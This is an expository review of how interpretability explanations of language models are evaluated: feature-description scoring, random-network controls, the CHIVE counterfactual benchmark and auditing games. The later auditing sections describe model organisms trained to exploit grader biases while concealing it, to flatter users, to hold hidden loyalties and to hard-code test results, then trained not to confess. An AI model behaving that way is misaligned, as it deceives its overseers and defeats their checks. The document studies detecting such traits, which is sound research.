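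Detection scoring gives the reader an easier task than simulation. Given a description and several whole passages, the reader picks out the passages on which the component fires. In a variant called fuzzing, every passage has some highlighted tokens, and the reader judges whether those tokens activate the component. A description that names the right tokens but omits the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. Both tests are also much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that simulation with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700 per million features, compared with $125 for detection or fuzzing.

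In a third approach, a language model writes new passages that should activate the component if the description is right. Researchers then run the target model on these passages and count how many activate the component.

A bad description can score well on any of these measures. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Suppose the feature fires most strongly on "stop" after "don't", random passages never contain "stop", and the reader applies each description perfectly. The table shows how many passages the reader would classify correctly.

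| Test passages | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 strongest activations (all "don't stop") and 5 random passages | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 25 with "don't stop", 25 with "won't stop" and 50 random passages | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| The same 50 activating passages, 25 random ones and 25 with phrases like "bus stop" | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

The first row uses the usual mix of passages for simulation scoring, and neither mistake shows up. In the second row, the broad description still looks perfect because no random passage can reveal its mistake. In the last row, the two descriptions tie again because the broad one causes 25 false alarms and the narrow one misses 25 real cases.

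Benchmark builders should therefore report precision and recall separately. Precision is how often the component fires on passages that fit the description, and recall is how often the description fits passages on which the component fires. In the last row, the broad description has a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, while the narrow one has 100% and 50%. Passages newly written from a description test only its precision. Every sentence written from the narrow description would contain "don't stop" and activate the feature, so that description would get a perfect score.

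### A test of the best neuron descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in the descriptions by Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of all the neurons Bills and colleagues described had scores that high.

To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description. The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on the word "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

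The simulation scores missed these errors because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a description reads "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron fires only on "2000". The mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages does, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

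With one such passage in a thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the target as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as representing years, they would run the target on "The year after 2000 is", save the neuron's value, and insert it while the target processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran such tests on single neurons and groups of neurons, for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations.

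On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions of the right concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons described as representing numbers had more effect than random ones. But neurons chosen only because their activations tracked the relevant tokens had far more effect on every task, so the descriptions would have been little help to someone trying to change the model's behaviour.

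Inaccurate descriptions may not be the only reason for the failures. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and even the well-chosen groups contained hundreds of neurons. If GPT-2 XL spreads each concept over many neurons, a correct description of one neuron would also fail this test.

Later researchers have dealt with only some of these problems. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units than neurons. Detection scoring uses more passages and includes weak activations, but the passages on which the component doesn't fire are usually random, so they rarely show that a description is too broad. EleutherAI tried taking harder passages from features with similar directions, but left the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that fire together. Descriptions are also still vague. More than 30% of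 the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just the toppings. They suggest that it might be better to write descriptions in a programming language.

### What a score should beat

Some of the controls for these tests are older than language-model explainers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, the maps from some popular methods barely changed, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the classifier had learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes. They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task can memorise labels,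 so its score on a real property is evidence only to the extent that it exceeds its score on the control task.

The study by Huang and colleagues shows why a probe needs such a control. When they trained a probe to combine the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions, the F1 score rose to 0.73. A probe on 16 random neurons scored 0.69, so most of that performance didn't depend on the descriptions.

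The easiest control is to shuffle the descriptions, so that the reader gets one that belongs to another component. In a test without a probe, random pairings of neurons and descriptions got an F1 score of 0.00, so the GPT-4 descriptions did contain information about their own neurons. As with swapped activations, the test is harder when the swap is between closely related components, such as two features that fire on different uses of "stop".

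Researchers should also test descriptions on weak activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* proposes that a description should make sense on a diverse set of inputs, but one written from the strongest examples may fit only those. EleutherAI found that such descriptions were too narrow and did worse across the full range of activations than descriptions written from a random sample. However, Paulo and colleagues report that sampling evenly from strong and weak activations sometimes produces descriptions too broad to be meaningful. For models that process images, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most human evaluations compare a description only with the inputs that activate a neuron most, which measures recall and ignores precision.

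Another control keeps part of a sparse autoencoder random during training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied it to autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary trained model. GPT-4o mini then described 200 features from each version. In detection scoring, the descriptions scored 0.90 for a normal autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points.

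This result is less damaging than it sounds because the high score doesn't come from random features. Detection scoring tests only when a feature fires. The encoder determines that, and in this version it trained normally. The directions determine only what a feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. Training could also change the directions, since "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows training to supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length. The more relevant control for a description is to fix the encoder at random values instead. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

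The researchers have stronger evidence against using reconstruction to measure an autoencoder's quality. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71% of the variance in these activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An accurate description of an autoencoder's feature is therefore not evidence that the target model uses that feature as a unit.

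### A target that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a direct equivalent of Adebayo and colleagues' check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions of each, for example by replacing every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random versions. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

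The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so the test could still detect a complete lack of structure.

The difference between these two conditions suggests where the high scores come from. In a random model, a token still has the same input vector each time it appears, and random layers seem to preserve much of that regularity. A feature can therefore fire reliably on one token without the model having learned anything. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activations over different tokens:

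$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions.

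The descriptions can hide this difference. In one random model, the strongest examples of a feature were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only that description might conclude that the random model had a concept of authority.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like these to a well-known neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that researchers should test every explanation of a model against explicit alternatives, such as that a random network would have produced the same finding.

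Many interpretability researchers were less alarmed. In a forum thread called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse" than those from real models. Another pointed out that features that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe, and that all three example features they had checked from the random models were of this kind. This commenter added that Bricken and colleagues had run the same control on a one-layer model in 2023. That study also found many single-token features in the random version, but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others.

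Heap and colleagues agree with much of this. Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title puts the emphasis on the metrics. They explicitly don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a high average score means, and the control settles that question. "Fires on the token 'Stark'" would be an accurate description and would deserve a high score even if the component reflected nothing the target had learned, because the score only measures whether a description matches its component.

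A benchmark can separate these questions by reporting scores for the trained and random versions at the same layer, and by treating single-token features separately. EleutherAI finds single-token features by putting a token that activates a feature among 19 random tokens and checking whether the feature still fires. If it usually does, the feature doesn't depend on context, and a list of tokens would describe it as well as any sentence.

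### Scoring a component without describing it

A description can score low because the explainer wrote it badly or because the component has no pattern to describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these two causes by leaving out the description. A reader sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

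Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a small model and were right 64% of the time. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this scoring. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, but it was well above chance even for the weakest.

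If readers can find the odd passage but the feature's description scores badly, the problem is probably the explainer. If readers can't find it, a better explainer is unlikely to help, at least with passages of this length (32 tokens). The test doesn't replace the random-weights control, though, because readers would very easily spot the odd passage if four had "Stark" highlighted and the fifth had some other word.

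The test also reveals features whose meaning changes with their strength. In one version, all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength from the other four. If a feature only marked a concept as present or absent, strong and weak examples should look alike, and readers should find the odd one out at close to chance. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. A single phrase therefore can't fully describe many of these features. But the model did worse than chance at finding a strong example among weak ones, so part of the pattern may come from how the model approaches the task.

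### Does changing the component have the described effect?

Some components are easier to describe by what they do than by when they fire. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that fires on an unrelated mix of function words and punctuation, but makes the model more likely to write "she", "her" and "herself". The description "promotes feminine pronouns" is accurate, but it would hardly help a reader predict when the feature fires.

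Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring is a test for such descriptions. The target continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature changed, for instance by making it stronger. A separate language model, the scorer, then calculates how probable the description is after reading each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

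where $z$ is the description. If the changed text is full of "she" and "her", "promotes feminine pronouns" becomes more probable and the score is positive. If the change has no visible effect, or an effect unrelated to the description, the score should be around zero. Paulo and colleagues report that this method can explain features that the tests based on firing miss.

As in other steering experiments, researchers should compare the feature with a random direction of the same strength. They should also score other features' descriptions, because a vague description such as "affects the style of the text" could fit many changes.

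Korznikov and colleagues show that random components can also do well on a causal test. They changed a model's features for "Paris" so that the model would place the city in Japan but still connect it with the French language. The score combined success at changing one fact with success at preserving others. A normal autoencoder scored 0.72 to 0.74 at most settings, and one with completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Before each test, a training step chose which of the autoencoder's 73,728 features to change. With so many features, even random directions may include a useful combination, much as a powerful probe can fit arbitrary labels.

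A feature can also match its description closely but have little influence on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple in *MIB*, and found features that fired much more for one name than for others. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the raw scores behind its word probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed at once, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. The most selective features also tended to have the smallest effects (correlation −0.56). The study covers only one model and one kind of sentence, and other parts of the model may have compensated for the missing features. Still, a detection test would have given its highest scores to features whose removal changed few of the model's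 answers.

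## Testing whether explanations help predict or audit a model

An accurate explanation may still be useless, so some researchers measure uplift, the difference between a reader's scores with and without the explanations. The reader's task has usually been to predict how a model would behave on a changed input or to audit a model for something hidden. Explanations of activations have helped with some audits, but they gave no uplift in a recent prediction test with more than a thousand questions.

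### Predicting behaviour on a changed input

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues proposed a standard they call counterfactual simulatability, under which an explanation of one output should allow a reader to work out what the model would do on other inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates this with a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers "yes" and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

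Let $M(x')$ be the model's output on a new input $x'$, and $h_e(x')$ the output that a reader expects after reading the explanation $e$. If the explanation gives no basis for a guess, $h_e(x') = \bot$. The precision of the explanation is how often the reader's guesses are right:

$$\text{precision} = P\big(h_e(x') = M(x') \mid h_e(x') \neq \bot\big)$$

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also want explanations to generalise, meaning to reveal something about inputs the reader hasn't seen, and they measure this separately. Nobody can predict a long text output exactly, but an explanation can still narrow the possibilities, for instance from all summaries of a news story to those that mention the opening ceremony.

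High precision isn't the same as uplift, because the reader might have guessed correctly without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader $P$ predict twice:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Both times, the reader has the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the changed input $x'$. The second time, it also has the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design with both people and language models as readers. These studies test explanations that a model gives of its own answers, but the design works equally well for descriptions of activations.

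### Explanations that give the answer away

If the reader's task is to predict the model's answer to the original question, an explanation can help just by stating that answer. Hase and colleagues call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They estimate that human-written explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They want to know whether explanations also help in other ways, though they don't consider a leaking explanation bad.

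Their correction has three steps. They check whether the reader can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input, and divide the explanations into those that leak and those that don't. They calculate the average gain in accuracy within each group. Then they average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

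Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak, and these raise the reader's accuracy from 60% to 100%. The other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The ordinary uplift is 35 percentage points, but the corrected score is (40 − 10)/2 = 15.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats an objection from earlier work that heavy leakage can make this method unreliable. At a leakage rate of 97%, only 3% of the explanations determine half the score, so the result will be very noisy. Asking about a changed input avoids much of the problem, because the reader already has the original answer with or without the explanation, and an explanation that only restates it adds no information.

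For explanations of activations, it also matters when the activations are taken, because an explainer given activations from after the target model's answer may recover that answer by text inversion.

### Turning odd behaviour into questions with known answers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used counterfactual simulatability to test tools that read activations. Several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. The team needed many cases of real behaviour with known causes, so they built an automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

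One case began with a user who asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and then adds min. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually wrote that it returns 2 to 9. CHIVE finds and investigates a case like this as follows:

1. The target model writes 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
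2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, in this case whether a response puts the top of the range near "max". The question stays the same from then on.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause. The target writes 30 new responses to each version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the question to every response.
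4. A judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed cause. Investigations with an average rating below 8 out of 10 drop out.
5. Opus 4.8 selects up to four experiments, and each becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim is true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15.

The next table applies these thresholds to some of the edits to the `randomNum` prompt.

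| Edit | Responses with the wrong range | A claim about this edit would be |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) | – |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) | True |
| Rename them to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | True |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

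Gemma's mistake evidently came from the parameter names. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each comes from an edit that Opus selected as promising. For instance, many readers would expect an explanatory comment to fix the mistake. Leaving out changes between 15 and 50 points reduces the number of wrong labels, since a rate based on 30 responses can easily move ten points by chance.

Opus also proposes a full explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as the truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The labels depend only on measured rates, so a weaker investigator would produce fewer interesting claims but not more false labels.

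Three filters then remove claims that would be unfair to ask about. First, a claim must have a concrete mechanism, which rules out cases like a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. Second, the result must hold when another agent makes the same edit in its own words. Third, the edit must change only one thing. For Gemma, these filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

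### Three tools and no uplift

The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and one claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five requests to one tool, which was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The reader could ask the oracle about any part of the conversation. With either autoencoder, it could choose up to 32 tokens per request. It then got a description of each activation from the natural language autoencoder, or a list of the 15 strongest features with their descriptions from the sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other models as readers. The scores are AUCs.

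| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the readers, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The team also varied the number of requests from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per request from 16 to 64. With Opus as the reader, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The tools didn't help with Qwen3 8B as the target either, with or without written reasoning. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 had optimised the prompts and settings overnight. For short conversations, the researchers gave the reader the autoencoder's description of every token so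 that it couldn't miss the important ones, but this didn't help either.

The tools did affect the readers' answers. Depending on the tool, between 8% and 16% of Opus's yes-or-no verdicts changed. The autoencoder mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With it, Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The autoencoder seems to have changed how cautious Opus was in general more than it improved what Opus knew about the target.

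Some individual explanations did help, but others misled the reader. For `randomNum`, the autoencoder described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the names as the cause. In another case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of a different tool, although the user hadn't named a channel. The autoencoder's explanations described making up examples of famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer, so the reader wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the explanations, the reader had noticed that "xqc" occurred in the prompt only as that default.

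To answer these questions, a reader has to know whether one thing causes another, and the explanations almost never contained that information. Karvonen and colleagues examined the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of them (0.6%). Searching the explanations of every token, rather than just those the reader had chosen, raised the share to only 1.2%.

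Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, with an AUC of 0.60. But the reader could already get an AUC of 0.77 on the same claims from the conversation alone, and adding the hints raised this by only 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated what the conversation already showed.

A control with explanations from unrelated conversations would make these results easier to interpret. If Gemini did just as badly with them, the amount of text would be the likely problem. If it did better, the content of the real explanations must have misled it.

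In the same study, uplift depended heavily on the reader. The team trained target models to explain their own odd behaviour, using CHIVE's investigations as examples, and gave the explanations to five readers of different ability. The weakest readers predicted the target's behaviour better with the explanations, but the strongest did worse. The explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and a strong reader loses more by trusting them because it could already predict well from the conversation. A test with only one reader could have suggested either that the explanations help or that they hurt, depending on the reader chosen. The models improved when the team trained them directly on true and false claims, but no more than a different model trained on the same claims. The improvement therefore isn't evidence of privileged access.

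### Audits in which the tools did help

The tools had done better in auditing games, where an auditor investigates a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden trait (a "model organism"). The natural language autoencoder paper reports one such game with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in its grader. Researchers had trained this model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases that all such graders supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases without admitting it, for example by putting chocolate in recipes.

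The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish in its report that the target was exploiting biases the target had learned about as a known phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. According to Anthropic, when auditors had no access to the training data, those with an autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, and those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

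The benefit depended on which training data the auditor could search. When it could search data from all stages of training, the autoencoder still raised its win rate. When it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the fictional study, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors did better with only the pretraining data than with data from all stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this is because the auditor expects misbehaviour to come from later training and spends its time searching there if it can. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not the idea that connects them.

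Two details of the set-up could favour the autoencoder. The explainer started as a copy of the target, so the fictional study was already in its weights. The researchers think training drew out this hidden knowledge. That is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, but it doesn't show that the information came from the activations. An autoencoder made from ordinary Haiku 3.5 would test this. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule because it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, and they checked the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, but the change mainly benefits auditors with tools for reading internals.

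A single model with one hidden motive is a narrow basis for ranking tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. The researchers implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method (SFT) shows the model good answers, and the stricter one (KTO) also penalises confessions.

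An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The next table shows the results when it also had one of five tools that use the target's internals, averaged over the tools.

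| How the researchers implanted the behaviour | Training against confessions | Effect of the tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | Roughly unchanged, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stricter | Down by 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | Stricter | Down by 3.8 percentage points |

The average uplift was therefore limited to one of the four groups, although individual tools sometimes made a large difference in that group. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 with an activation oracle.

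The best tools didn't use the model's internals. In one, a second language model writes many varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. It also revealed the opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 attempts, one more than the oracle. Interpretability tools clearly helped on the easiest models compared with chat alone, but not on the benchmark as a whole or compared with the strongest alternative. Karvonen and colleagues' description of *AuditBench* as a case where these tools provided clear uplift is therefore too broad.

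Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence doesn't always lead to a successful audit. Some agents hardly used their tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. In one case, the target had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A benchmark that scores only the final verdict can't distinguish an uninformative explanation from an informative one that the agent failed to use, so a judge should also check whether the tool's output contains the relevant evidence.

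### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Karvonen and colleagues propose that the audits were easier because fine-tuning on a narrow subject puts something unusual into the activations. A model trained to conceal the word "gold" may represent gold even while it processes an unrelated prompt, so an auditor can find the secret by looking for words that don't fit the prompt. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was in the prompt, so "max" and "min" did not stand out when an explanation mentioned them.

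Good evidence for such traces comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, including Taboo models and models trained on false facts or bad advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average differences still revealed its subject. The researchers read these differences with Patchscopes and also used them to steer the models. When asked for a joke about a barista, a steered model that had been trained to love cats answered with "a cozy cat coffee".

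They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 82% of the organisms from the results alone, and for 91% after five exchanges with the models. An agent with no access to the activation differences identified it for only 39%, even after fifty exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always representing baking. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the constant trace had made those predictions worse. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little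 or no trace.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces, even at one unrelated example for every ten on the subject. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially one small Llama model, which may partly explain why the traces weakened.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They implanted three harmless traits in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They trained seven versions of each model with different methods and adjusted the training until all versions showed the trait about equally often. The success of activation oracles and other tools still varied widely between versions.

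Two ways of making a model organism usually produced traits that were harder to read:

- The researchers inserted the trait into a normal stage of the model's training, in which it learns to prefer one answer over another, instead of adding it at the end. This is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise by accident, but it is expensive and requires the original training data.
- They had a model with the trait write answers, and trained a different, ordinary model on them. Activation oracles revealed the trait in 16.3% of cases for these "students", compared with 41.1% for models trained directly.

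Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because a student learns the trait from otherwise normal answers, while the original training data often have an unnatural style. They found no consistent benefit from mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the trait clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing reliably weakened the traces, but they had not kept the strength of the trait constant.

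These results support part of the proposed reconciliation. An explainer's success on a model organism can depend on the training method, even when the organism's behaviour is the same. A benchmark should therefore include several training methods for each trait, match and report how often the trait appears, and include students as hard cases. The evidence is still limited to small models with harmless traits. Most of the stronger results came from comparing the organism with its original version, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

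But the tasks also differ, because an auditor has to find what is unusual about a model, while a CHIVE reader has to judge whether one particular thing causes another. Explanations may be better suited to finding unusual content, whether or not it came from fine-tuning. Researchers could separate these possibilities by writing CHIVE claims about model organisms. If the tools still gave no uplift, the difference would more likely come from the kind of question than from the fine-tuning.

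### Finding hypotheses or choosing between them

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can reply that the tools are meant for generating hypotheses, not for prediction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them this way, with an auditor then testing the hypotheses by other means. On this view, an unreliable explanation can still be valuable, because one good idea may save days of work. In the case of the English prompts with Russian replies, the researchers find it hard to imagine what they could have asked a question-answering tool to arrive at the same observation.

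Karvonen and colleagues tested whether those hypotheses could be reached without an autoencoder. They took four case studies from the autoencoder paper and described each behaviour without its cause. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the paper appeared, for five possible causes, and repeated this ten times. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess and how often it was among the first three.

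| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Russian to an English prompt | Translated prompts paired with untranslated answers | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a tool's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
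| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme in advance | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | Memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every behaviour and both models. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 tries. If so, the harder problem is choosing the right guess, and CHIVE tests this.

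This weakens the case that the autoencoder was needed in those four investigations, but doesn't prove it was unnecessary. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, and could have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. Published case studies are also likely to have causes that researchers could confirm, which may make them easier to guess than most. Finally, the guessing models started from a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may help when there is no such description, for instance when an auditor scans thousands of conversations for anything strange or looks for the trait of a model organism.

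*AuditBench* is an example of that situation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easy and coming up with the right one was hard, the opposite of the earlier finding. The two findings are compatible because it is much easier to guess why a model replied in Russian than to guess that it has a secret loyalty to Russia when nothing has drawn attention to that loyalty.

A fairer test of hypothesis generation would measure how much work the explanations save. Two investigators could study the same behaviour, one with explanations and one without, and be scored by how many experiments each needed to find the cause. An explanation would then count as useful if it led the investigator to test the right idea second instead of twentieth, even if they would eventually have reached it without help.

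### Causes that editing a prompt can't reveal

Anyone who can run the target model can answer a CHIVE question without an explanation, by making the edit. Karvonen and colleagues regard the benchmark as a stand-in for cases that can't be checked, with questions of the same form whose answers are known.

The reader can look at activations but can't change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. This rules out steering and patching, even if they would be an auditor's best tools. Nobody knows what a perfect reader would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The team can still compare tools by their uplift over the conversation alone, but if the uplift is zero, they can't tell whether the activations lack information about causes or current tools fail to extract it.

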